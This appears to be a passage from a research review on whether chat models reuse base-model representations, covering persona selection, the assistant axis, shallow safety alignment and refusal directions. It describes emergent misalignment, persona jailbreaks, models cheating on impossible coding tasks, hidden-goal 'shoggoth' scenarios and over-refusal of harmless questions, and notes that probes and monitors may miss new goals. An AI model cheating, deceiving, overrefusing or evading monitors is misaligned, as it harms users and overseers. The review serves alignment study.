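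Costa and Vicente also looked for the collapse in the activations of Qwen3-235B. They recorded one activation for each of 1,000 character descriptions and measured how many directions the differences between characters occupy:

PR = (Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ²

Here λᵢ is the variance along the i-th principal direction. This participation ratio (PR) is 4 if the variance is split equally among four directions and 1 if it all lies along one. The ratio was lower in the insecure-code model than in the original or the secure-code model, especially in the last layers.

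A lower ratio can mean that the model has lost distinctions between characters, but it can also mean that one distinction has become stronger. If the four variances change from (1, 1, 1, 1) to (4, 1, 1, 1), the ratio falls from 4 to 2.6 even though all four distinctions remain. A model that had come to sort characters mainly into good and evil would show this pattern. Such reweighting would be easier than a loss of distinctions to reconcile with Aneja and colleagues' finding that the arrangement of personality directions stays highly stable after harmful fine-tuning.

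Re-aligning a misaligned model could help show whether fine-tuning damaged its ability to play distinct characters or only changed how strongly it favours each one. About 140 examples of secure code restored GPT-4o's ordinary behaviour. If the same training also returned the model's answers to Costa and Vicente's questionnaire to normal, that ability was probably never lost. The comparison would need a model trained on secure code from the start, since that training alone makes the answers less consistent.

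## The assistant persona in base models

Base models may supply the helpful assistant as well as the villains behind emergent misalignment. A base model can already write as a doctor, a tutor or a consultant, and post-training might make the assistant by picking one such character or blending several. But unlike a human consultant, the assistant talks to thousands of strangers at once, and its developer can retrain or delete it, so part of the assistant may have to be new.

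### A map of characters

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) had the chat models Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B play 275 roles, including reviewers, bards and ghosts, to locate the assistant among other characters. In each role, a model answered 240 questions under five system prompts. Another model judged whether each answer was fully in character, partly in character or not in character, and the team discarded the answers that were not. For each role, they averaged the middle-layer activations separately over the fully and partly in-character answers, which gave 377 to 463 vectors per model.

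Next, they subtracted the overall average and ran principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which the vectors differ most, then the perpendicular direction that accounts for most of the remaining variation, and so on. In all three models, the first component ran from fanciful characters such as bards to roles such as analyst, engineer and reviewer. The team also recorded each model's default answers, without a role. Their average lay almost at the analysts' end of the first component, about 3 per cent of the way into the roles' range, and somewhere in the middle on the other leading components.

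The assistant axis itself is a difference in means:

a = mean(default answers) − mean(vectors for fully played roles)

The assistant axis had a cosine similarity above 0.71 with the first principal component at the middle layer of each model. Steering the chat models away from the assistant end made them more likely to fully adopt an assigned role. For example, Qwen playing an economist normally still said that Alibaba had developed it, but when steered, it said it was born in São Paulo.

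Steering towards the assistant end made persona jailbreaks less effective. Lu and colleagues also tried a gentler intervention that acts only when the activation drops below a floor τ on the axis:

h′ = h − v·min(h·v − τ, 0)

where v is the axis scaled to length one. Applied at 8 layers in Qwen and 16 in Llama, it cut harmful answers to these jailbreaks by nearly 60 per cent without an overall loss on four ability tests. So the axis does affect whether a chat model behaves as the assistant.

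### The axis in base models

Lu and colleagues repeated the analysis on the base model of Gemma 2 27B, using the answers the chat model had written. The first three components had cosine similarities of 0.93, 0.87 and 0.83 with the chat model's, and the default assistant again lay at one end of the first component. The vectors for individual roles had cosine similarities above 0.99, but this is less impressive because each vector is an average activation. It includes everything the answers have in common, which may account for most of the similarity.

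The match between components is better evidence, but it only concerns how the models represent text they are given. A bard's answers use different words from an analyst's, so two models could produce similar components because both distinguish florid from technical prose, even if they represent an assistant differently. Running the same analysis on word counts would show how much of the first component reflects style.

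To test steering, Lu and colleagues took the axis from the chat versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B and added it to the base models, a case of backward transfer. The base models then completed openings such as "My job is to" and "I would describe myself as", 400 times at each steering strength. Steering towards the assistant produced more characters who were therapists or consultants and fewer with a religious or spiritual purpose. The characters also described themselves as friendlier and more helpful. In Gemma they became less outgoing and less anxious, and in Llama they became less creative and less curious.

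Lu and colleagues conclude that the axis mainly inherits helpful human characters from pretraining and acquires other associations, such as being an AI, during post-training. The claim about pretraining seems right, because the base models' later layers turned a direction from the chat model into recognisably related output, though the paper describes no comparison with random directions in this test. But as with refusal, successful backward transfer doesn't rule out that post-training also added something the base model can't use. Steering the base model with only the part of the chat model's axis that is perpendicular to the base model's own axis would help test this, as it would for refusal.

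### Features for explaining and advising

OpenAI's search for the toxic persona latent looked at latents that became more active after fine-tuning on bad advice. *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* (OpenAI, December 2025) uses the same dictionary from the GPT-4o base model to study the 1,000 latents whose activity fell the most. Researchers added each latent back to the misaligned models at a fixed strength to see whether the models' answers improved.

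Seven of the ten most effective latents activate on answers in question-and-answer text, explanations or advice, including one that activates on supportive personal anecdotes with tips. The other three activate on sad news, quotations in official announcements and formal documents. These three make it harder to interpret the list as a description of the assistant, because a mournful or bureaucratic tone may simply be incompatible with the sarcasm and cartoonish villainy of the misaligned models.

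The most effective latent had also lost the most activity. On web pages, it responds to instructional and explanatory text whose tone reminded the researchers of ChatGPT. In conversations, it is most active at the end of the marker that opens the assistant's message, where it is the strongest latent in the dictionary. Restoring it brought both misaligned and incoherent answers below 1 per cent in every misaligned model. The other effective latents all made the answers less coherent.

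Subtracting these helpful latents from the original chat model often did little to misalign it, whereas adding the toxic persona latent misaligned the original model and subtracting it made misaligned models less so. OpenAI interprets the helpful latents as protecting against misalignment and the toxic ones as driving it. The asymmetry would also arise if the assistant consisted of many overlapping features, because the remaining features would keep the model helpful when one was removed.

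As with the toxic persona latent, a base model's dictionary can only contain features the base model had. But the method didn't guarantee that one latent for explanatory web text would also be the strongest at the start of the assistant's turn. This result is good evidence that GPT-4o's assistant reuses something from pretraining, although ChatGPT transcripts in the pretraining data may have contributed.

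### The persona selection account

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) combines such findings into a general account in which a base model learns to simulate many characters, and post-training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. Its authors work at Anthropic and credit the basic idea to earlier writers.

The formal version of *the persona selection model* treats each training example as evidence about who the assistant is. If x is a prompt and y the answer that training rewards, the weight of each possible character c changes roughly as in Bayes' rule:

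new weight of c ∝ old weight of c × P(y | x, c)

On this account, insecure code makes a model malicious in general because repeated examples make a malicious author the best explanation. In an invented case, the author could be a competent programmer, with a weight of 0.90, a careless one, with 0.08, or a malicious one, with 0.02. They would give a certain kind of insecure answer with probability 0.01, 0.3 and 0.6 respectively. After one such answer, the weights are 0.20, 0.53 and 0.27, so carelessness is the best explanation. After three, the malicious programmer has the largest weight, 0.67.

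The account also covers a model that, after learning to use archaic bird names, gave the number of US states as 38, as it was in the late nineteenth century. It also explains why training on insecure code stops causing broad misalignment if the prompts ask for insecure code, since a helpful programmer would then write it too.

Marks and colleagues also point to assistants that talk as if they were human. Claude has written of "our ancestors", and while running a vending machine business, it told a customer it was wearing a navy blue blazer. This is weaker evidence, since a model could copy such phrases from human text without simulating anyone in particular.

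Two other studies are relevant to persona selection. *Story Imprinting* (2026) fine-tuned models on third-person stories about human characters and found that the characters' traits could carry over to the assistant. The stories didn't say what kind of character the assistant is, so the model must represent the assistant and the humans in partly the same way. *Whether, Not Which* (2026) reports that emotion probes have the same AUROC in base and chat models, although post-training rearranges the geometry of the emotion representations. The paper's conclusion that this directly supports persona selection is too strong, because base models would need to represent emotions to predict the text of novels whether or not the assistant is a character learned from such text.

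A reader commenting on *the persona selection model* objected that most of the evidence could have supported it either way. If insecure code had not made models malicious, supporters could have said that most insecure code comes from careless people who mean well. A co-author of the post replied that the training examples look malicious rather than careless, because the flaws appear for no reason. The commenter disagreed, and conceded only that the bird names are harder to explain away.

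The invented numbers above show why the objection is serious. If the careless programmer were as likely as the malicious one to write the insecure answers, the malicious one's weight would never exceed 0.2, however many examples followed. The account can therefore predict either emergent misalignment or its absence, depending on probabilities that nobody measured beforehand.

### The alternatives its authors grant

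Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of a chat model's behaviour the assistant character explains. One extreme view is the "masked shoggoth", named after a monster in H. P. Lovecraft's fiction, in which the network has alien goals of its own and only plays the assistant. The opposite view is that the network is like an operating system, which runs the character but has no goals of its own.

An intermediate possibility is that post-training adds a simple router that chooses among characters. Suppose developers train a model to deny knowing about the 2024 Olympics. The model could learn to lie, or it could switch to a character whose knowledge ends in 2020 whenever the subject comes up. In the second case no character lies, but the system still deceives its users. Every character would come from the base model and only the switching rule would be new, so a transfer test that compared persona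 directions would find complete reuse and miss the switching rule.

The alternatives involve further layers of fiction. A second human-like character might be playing the assistant, perhaps unfaithfully. Or the model might be generating a story in which a helpful assistant later goes bad without intending to.

One experiment rules out the simplest version of persona selection, in which post-training affects only what the assistant says. In the prompt, a user flips a coin to choose between a task that Claude Sonnet 4.5 likes (a dice problem, for heads) and one it dislikes (poisoning a city's water, for tails). The model then continues the user's message with the result of the flip. It gave "heads" a probability of 88 per cent and "tails" 1 per cent, and the preference held across many variants. The base model gave each outcome about 50 per cent. Marks and colleagues note three possible explanations: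 a "shoggoth" (an agent behind the persona with its own goals) could be choosing the result, the model could be writing a story that tends to favour the assistant, or the assistant's traits could be affecting how the model writes other characters.

### What no character in the base model supplies

Some traits that developers want have no obvious human counterpart. Marks and colleagues list comfort with being switched off, being modified, and having no lasting memory, as well as the ability to coordinate with many copies of oneself. Fiction rarely contains such characters, so they recommend writing some and adding them to the training data. This is sensible, but it assumes that post-training can select only from characters the model has already learned. If a chat model acquires these traits without such texts, post-training has probably built them, or at least assembled them from parts that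 had never occurred together.

Some latents are specific to the chat model, including one in Gemma 2 2B that responds to questions about the model's own feelings. Marks and colleagues accept that such latents show that post-training teaches something new, but they don't know whether the new material extends the assistant character or is separate from it. They also warn that representations inherited from the base model may be easier to interpret than new ones. If so, researchers would find mostly inherited ones even if many were new.

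The account is consistent with much of this evidence because it allows training to refine the Assistant character. For instance, no character in the pretraining data knows Anthropic's format for calling software tools, but Marks and colleagues say the model learns that the Assistant knows it. One could describe any new ability this way, so the claim is hard to refute but not very informative.

It is also unclear whether the assistant was ever a single character. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) defines a persona as the traits, values and style that persist across one speaker's documents, and describes the assistant as a product of fragments from many speakers. If so, its values might be a mix that nobody intended. Moskvoretskii and colleagues found results consistent with this when they steered successive versions of OLMo-3 with vectors from pretraining. Supervised fine-tuning weakened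 only the effect of the impoliteness vector, and the effects of the evil and sycophancy vectors weakened only with preference training. If post-training had selected one polite and honest character, these effects would probably have weakened together.

More reinforcement learning could make the assistant less like anything in the pretraining data. Another commenter on *the persona selection model* expects such training to distort the character until the assistant can no longer be distinguished from the model. Marks and colleagues agree that much larger post-training runs could produce goals that belong to no character, though they did not find that their account became less useful as post-training grew in 2025.

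### Measuring selection and construction

To separate these possibilities, one could try to rebuild the chat model's assistant from the base model's characters. Let m be the chat model's average activation on its default answers, and let r₁ to rₙ be the base model's averages for n characters. Then fit

m = w₁r₁ + … + wₙrₙ + e, with every wᵢ ≥ 0 and w₁ + … + wₙ = 1

to make the remainder e as short as possible. One weight close to 1 would mean selection, and several substantial weights would mean a mixture. A long e would suggest construction, but e is never zero, so its length needs a yardstick. The chat model's pirate can provide one, if the researcher fits it in the same way from every base character except the pirate. The assistant is a special construction only if its remainder is clearly longer than those of ordinary roles.

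The base model should write the text for its own characters, because answers taken from the chat model would be in the assistant's style. The base model should also predate ChatGPT or have filtered training data, so that none of its characters is already a chat assistant.

Even a long remainder could reflect only formatting. To check, the researcher would remove e from the chat model's activations as it answers questions about shutdown, memory and its own nature. If only the layout of the answers changed, the characters inherited from the base model would be enough to explain what the assistant says on these subjects. If the assistant's views changed while it remained coherent, and removing other roles' remainders had no such effect, then post-training would have added something to the character itself.

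Researchers could also use persona selection to predict the effects of fine-tuning in advance. They can estimate P(y | x, c) by prompting a base model with a description of character c and reading off the probability of each training answer. They could then compute the new weight on each character and publish a forecast of how the model will behave on unrelated questions before training it. The most useful datasets would be those for which the careless and the malicious programmer lead to opposite forecasts.

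## Whether reused representations make alignment sturdy or brittle

People draw opposite conclusions from the idea that post-training mostly selects among concepts and characters the base model already has. Optimists conclude that the hardest part of alignment, getting a machine to grasp what people mean by harm or honesty, is over before alignment training begins. Pessimists point out that whatever post-training suppressed is still in the model and could come back. Since both sides accept the idea, more evidence for it won't settle their disagreement, which depends on the other steps in each argument.

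### The case for optimism

John Wentworth's *Alignment By Default* (2020) made a version of the argument before today's chat models existed. It argues that systems with strong predictive power will use "natural abstractions", which summarise the information about one part of the world that matters for predicting distant parts, because a network can't pass along every detail. If people rely on the same summaries, the network's concepts will resemble theirs. Wentworth then asks whether human values are among these abstractions.

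Cosmos Institute's *Alignment By Default?* (2026) argues more confidently that learning language at scale also gives a model strong tendencies towards normal human behaviour, so that alignment comes along with capability. Older arguments about AI risk assumed that nobody could convey to a computer what they meant or valued. A forum post, *alignment is proven tractable*, argues that this assumption has failed, which makes alignment tractable but not solved. Quintin Pope and Nora Belrose put the risk of human extinction from AI at 1 per cent in their 2023 essay "AI is easy to control", according to Steven Byrnes's reply, *Thoughts on "AI is easy to control" by Pope & Belrose*. Byrnes is much more pessimistic.

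Applied to base and chat models, the optimistic argument has four steps:

1. Pretraining gives the model human concepts of harm, honesty and helpfulness.
2. Post-training only has to select them.
3. The chat model then acts on those concepts, and not on something that merely coincided with them in training.
4. The concepts stay where they were, so probes trained on the base model can monitor the chat model.

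The first step is well supported for simple concepts. Du and colleagues' truth direction from the base model worked about as well in the chat model as the chat model's own direction, and Tsatsos's probes for unsafe prompts kept nearly all their accuracy when transferred. But a model can recognise a false statement about a city, or an obviously dangerous request, without representing anything as complex as human values.

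Pessimists usually cite *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024), but it also contains some of the best evidence for the second step. The researchers tested the base versions of Llama 2 7B and Gemma 7B on 330 harmful instructions, and the models gave harmful answers 68.6 and 85.4 per cent of the time, respectively. When the researchers supplied the first few words of a refusal and let the models continue, harmful answers fell to between 2 and 16 per cent in Llama and between 1 and 14 per cent in Gemma, depending on the words. "I apologize, but I cannot" worked best. These base models could complete a refusal without any further training, so post-training only had to make them start one. ChatGPT transcripts can't explain the Llama result, because Llama 2's pretraining data predates them. So even if a base model's refusal direction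 transfers poorly, the model may still be able to refuse.

The third step is the most doubtful. In *Quick takes on "AI is easy to control"* (2023), Nate Soares expects AI systems to predict easily what people want, but to care about things that match those wants only under narrow training conditions. He expects the match to fail as circumstances and abilities change. He compares this to birth control, whose inventors understood reproduction well but weren't motivated to maximise their number of descendants.

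Probes can't answer this objection, and ablation and steering can do so only for the prompts that researchers tested. Learning that every concept the model uses came from pretraining doesn't help much either. If graders reward answers that look good to them, training may select the concept of pleasing an examiner, which is also common in human text.

Monitoring works, but Tsatsos and Duan found that old probes may need a new threshold or repair after further training. OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) proposes using features like the toxic persona latent as an early warning during training. That should work for misbehaviour that activates a known feature, but the base model's dictionary has no features for new kinds of misbehaviour.

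It also matters which token a probe reads. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) inserted the tokens that normally open the assistant's turn into the middle of responses and read the activations there. The later these tokens were inserted, the easier it became to separate harmful responses from harmless ones. The last ordinary token gave a much weaker signal. Information about harm therefore remains available deep into a response, but it is clearest at tokens that have no special role in pretraining. Researchers would have to test whether a probe trained on the base model can detect it at those tokens.

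### The case for brittleness

*Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) draws the opposite conclusion from the same premise. If reinforcement learning only changes how often a model uses existing abilities, safety training only makes existing refusals more frequent. The model can still produce harmful text, and the training is unlikely to cover situations unlike its examples. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* raises a similar concern, that values added after pretraining can be "a thin overlay".

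A 2025 study by Ji and colleagues gives this worry some empirical support. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) summarises the study as showing that further fine-tuning quickly erases behaviour learned in earlier fine-tuning, while behaviour learned in pretraining is far more robust.

The pessimistic argument also has four steps:

1. Post-training leaves unwanted behaviours and personas in the model.
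2. It holds them back with something small, such as a few directions or the first few tokens of an answer.
3. Small changes are easy to reverse.
4. Later training or pressure from users can therefore bring the unwanted behaviour back.

There is plenty of evidence that bad behaviour remains available after post-training, including the toxic vectors that survived preference training in GPT-2 medium and the toxic persona latent in GPT-4o. But good behaviour also remains available, since OpenAI restored a misaligned GPT-4o with about 120 correct examples. Reuse therefore suggests that behaviour is easy to change, but not that it will get worse, which depends on the pressures on the model after post-training.

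Huang, Chen and Dong (2026) model such reversals mathematically in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*. They divide the change in alignment during fine-tuning into two parts. The "driving force" depends on how the new training data relate to aligned and non-aligned answers. The "rebound force" depends on how aligned the model already is and how narrow its output distribution is, and a narrower distribution makes reversal stronger. Neither part includes the origin of the model's representations as a factor. On this account, a behaviour that post-training built from nothing could rebound as strongly as one inherited from the base model.

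Ji and colleagues' result doesn't quite support the pessimistic argument either. It compares behaviour learned in pretraining with behaviour learned later, and the difference could be due to the amount of pretraining. If pretrained behaviour is hard to erase, good concepts from pretraining should also be hard to erase, and the fragile part would be the link between those concepts and the assistant's behaviour.

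### The first few tokens

The best-known version of the second step comes from Qi and colleagues, who call safety alignment shallow if it changes the base model's predictions mainly over the first few tokens of an answer, just enough to start a refusal. In Llama 2 and Gemma, they found that the aligned and base models' predictions on harmful answers differed most at those tokens. An answer that doesn't open with a refusal is therefore much more likely to continue harmfully. A small amount of harmful fine-tuning, which changes predictions for the opening tokens most, can also undo much of the safety training.

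"Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep" uses the training data to explain why models often fail to refuse once a response has started harmfully. People who write example answers don't start helping with a crime and then refuse halfway through. In reinforcement learning, a model that has learned to open with a refusal almost never produces a harmful opening, so it is almost never penalized for continuing one.

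*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) adds a theorem about why SFT and DPO produce this pattern. The basic idea is visible in the SFT loss for a single token, −log p, where p is the probability of the correct token. Its gradient with respect to that token's score is

p − 1

Suppose a base model gives the first token of a refusal a probability of 0.02 but, once the refusal has begun, gives each following token 0.95. The gradient is −0.98 at the first token and −0.05 at each later one, so nearly all the training signal comes from the first token. The theorem extends this argument to many training steps. Updates at later positions stay small as long as the predictions there stay close to the base model's. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) also finds that gradients concentrate on early tokens, but attributes this partly to the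 longer context on which later tokens depend.

This supports the pessimists' view that reuse makes alignment brittle. The base model can already finish a refusal once it has begun, so training has little to change after the opening.

Changing the training data or method can break the link, however. Qi and colleagues trained a model on answers that start harmfully and then turn into refusals. This changed the model's predictions deeper into the answer and often made it more robust. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) divides preference training into stages and measures how strongly the trained model suppresses the tokens of harmful answers. Between tokens 20 and 100, suppression averaged 9.0 across three models, compared with 3.3 for standard DPO.

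Other recent methods have the model reason about a request before it answers. In *ShallowDefend* (2026), the effect of training spreads across the model's assessment of the request, peaks around its decision and then fades. *SAVeR²* (2026), which trains safety reasoning with reinforcement learning, reports that the trained model's predictions differ greatly from the base model's throughout its responses to safety prompts, but very little on general prompts. Each paper evaluates its own method, and a large difference isn't necessarily an improvement. Even so, the results suggest that shallowness isn't a fixed property of post-training. *ShallowDefend* still describes current models as shallow, but it cites Qi and colleagues, who tested Llama 2 and the first Gemma.

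### One base model, three training methods

To separate a representation's origin from the way training used it, researchers can train the same base model by several methods. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (Nguyen, Dras and Naseem, 2026) did this with Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B, comparing ordinary SFT, reasoning-augmented SFT (Ra-SFT) and odds ratio preference optimisation (ORPO). In Ra-SFT, the training examples explain why a request is safe or harmful before responding. ORPO learns from pairs of better and worse answers, as DPO does, but without a frozen copy of the model.

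In all three base models, every method produced a refusal direction that differed from the base model's and from those of the other methods. The SFT and ORPO directions were closer to each other than to the Ra-SFT direction. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that the refusal direction depends on the training objective as well as the data.

That conclusion needs two qualifications. ORPO requires pairs of answers, so it used a different dataset, with 11,179 prompts instead of the 20,000 in the SFT mixture. Nguyen and colleagues also don't compare repeated runs of the same method. In Gemma's late layers, the cosine similarity between the SFT and ORPO directions fell from 0.8 to 0.72. Drake and Eberstadt found similarities of 0.75 to 0.84 between misalignment directions from separate runs on the same data, so two SFT runs might differ almost as much as SFT and ORPO did. The larger difference between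 Ra-SFT and the others is more convincing because it appeared in all three models.

ORPO left the fewest harmful answers, but it made Gemma refuse 31.6 per cent of XSTest's harmless questions, against 0.8 per cent after Ra-SFT. Nguyen and colleagues then steered each model towards refusal with its own refusal direction. The table shows the results for Gemma and Qwen at the highest steering strength, at layers chosen because the refusal direction was prominent there. MMLU is a test of general knowledge.

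| Model and training | Harmful answers, unsteered | Harmful answers, steered | MMLU accuracy, unsteered | MMLU accuracy, steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, SFT | 43.2% | 35.2% | 52.5% | 53.0% |
| Gemma, Ra-SFT | 36.0% | 17.2% | 43.0% | 42.5% |
| Gemma, ORPO | 3.2% | 2.8% | 45.0% | 47.0% |
| Qwen, SFT | 32.8% | 5.6% | 59.0% | 30.0% |
| Qwen, Ra-SFT | 32.4% | 30.8% | 64.5% | 59.0% |
| Qwen, ORPO | 16.4% | 7.6% | 49.5% | 34.0% |

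The training method affects how a model responds to steering, but the effect differs between models. Of the methods tested, Ra-SFT made Gemma the most responsive but Qwen the least. The small effect of steering on ORPO-trained Gemma is hard to interpret because the model already gave few harmful answers. Each figure for harmful answers comes from a single run on 250 prompts, and unsteered rates for the same model varied by up to about two points, so small differences are unreliable.

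In Llama, steering at half this strength reduced MMLU accuracy to between 0 and 4 per cent after all three methods. Nguyen and colleagues take this as a sign that safety and general ability overlap in Llama but are separate in Gemma. However, they didn't increase the steering strength for models with longer activations, so the same strength disturbs a model with shorter activations more. If Llama's activations are much shorter than Gemma's, this simpler explanation alone could account for much of the contrast.

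They also used patching to find which components refusal depends on. In Llama, the component with the largest effect was a single attention head after SFT and a single MLP layer after Ra-SFT, whereas ORPO spread the effect over several MLP layers. In Gemma, both SFT and ORPO spread it fairly evenly across attention heads and MLP layers. A behaviour that depends on few components should be easier to undo. Since refusal was concentrated in some Llama models and distributed in another after the same pretraining, pretraining alone doesn't determine how brittle refusal is.

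Making refusal harder to undo may also make it harder to correct. Nguyen and colleagues wanted refusal to be distributed, separate from general ability and open to small corrections, but none of the methods achieved all three. The ORPO version of Gemma still refused 20.4 per cent of the harmless questions when steered away from refusal, and adjusting a single attention head didn't reduce these refusals.

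This experiment can't show whether a behaviour with no precursor in pretraining would be sturdier, because all the models started with some concept of harm. To test that, researchers have to vary the pretraining.

### Putting the values in earlier

*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* added short first-person moral reflections to about 10 per cent of the pretraining documents. The reflections follow a written constitution and come after a special token that marks the assistant. One 3-billion-parameter model was trained on them throughout pretraining, and another only in the final stage. Both models had the same pretraining tokens overall and the same post-training.

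The model with early reflections followed the constitution better. It also chose the risky option less often in moral dilemmas that its training hadn't targeted. It outperformed the late version on these dilemmas by 19 percentage points, compared with about 4 points in a smaller pair of models with less pretraining. Adding the reflections late worked at least as well for resisting jailbreaks. The benefits shrank if the post-training dialogues didn't match the persona from pretraining.

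Tice and colleagues found less advantage in starting early. After post-training, their model chose misaligned actions 13.2 per cent of the time if the documents about well-behaved AI had appeared throughout pretraining, and 15.2 per cent if they had appeared only in roughly the last 1 per cent. The two studies used different kinds of text and different tests, so they don't directly conflict. Both support the optimistic argument that selection works well, but only if pretraining has supplied a good character to select. The result with mismatched dialogues suggests that a good character isn't enough if post-training fails to connect it to the assistant.

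### What these comparisons miss about reinforcement learning

Many of the base-to-chat comparisons use models with fewer than 10 billion parameters and little or no reinforcement learning. Tice and colleagues used only SFT and DPO. Nguyen and colleagues excluded methods that generate new training data during training. The models that Tsatsos measured after reinforcement learning alone had barely changed.

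If a short training run changes a model's representations only slightly, that is weak evidence about the effects of a much longer run. Suppose a developer trains a large model for months to complete long tasks, with rewards only for final results. The model might pursue high scores in a way that no character in its pretraining data did. A probe trained on the base model would have no direction for such a goal. If the model instead used a concept of pleasing an examiner that it inherited from the base model, a transfer test would find complete reuse, even though the goal was still bad.

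The most relevant evidence from a large developer covers only behaviour. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) replaced 5 per cent of OpenAI's usual reinforcement learning data with conversations that reward traits such as truthfulness, caution and openness to correction. The resulting model scored higher than one trained on the usual data, with the same amount of computation, on 44 of 53 separately built alignment tests. The improvement was statistically significant on 30 tests, and the model did significantly worse on 3.

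In a second experiment, the added conversations were all about health, but the model improved on 17 of 19 tests outside health. Its score for not cheating on impossible programming tasks rose from 0.136 to 0.400. This looks like emergent misalignment in reverse, with narrow training on good behaviour having broad effects, as the persona selection account would predict. The low starting score also shows that the model still cheated often after the usual training.

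The model from the first experiment also kept more of its aligned behaviour than the comparison model after further training on inaccurate or unsafe medical answers. Jagadeesh and colleagues say that further work must isolate the causes. If the result holds up, reinforcement learning can make alignment sturdier as well as threaten it. But they didn't compare the models' internal representations, so the result could equally come from a stronger version of an inherited character or from something new.

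To tell these apart, researchers could test a model at intervals during a long reinforcement learning run, beginning with the starting checkpoint. They would give it tasks in which cheating earns more reward than an honest failure, and check whether the starting model's honesty direction still reduces cheating. They would also remove the part of the activation change that the starting model's dictionary can't reconstruct. If this stopped the cheating without harming other abilities, the training would have built something that monitors based on the starting model could miss. If the cheating continued and inherited directions controlled it, those monitors could detect it, provided someone had thought to look for the right concept.
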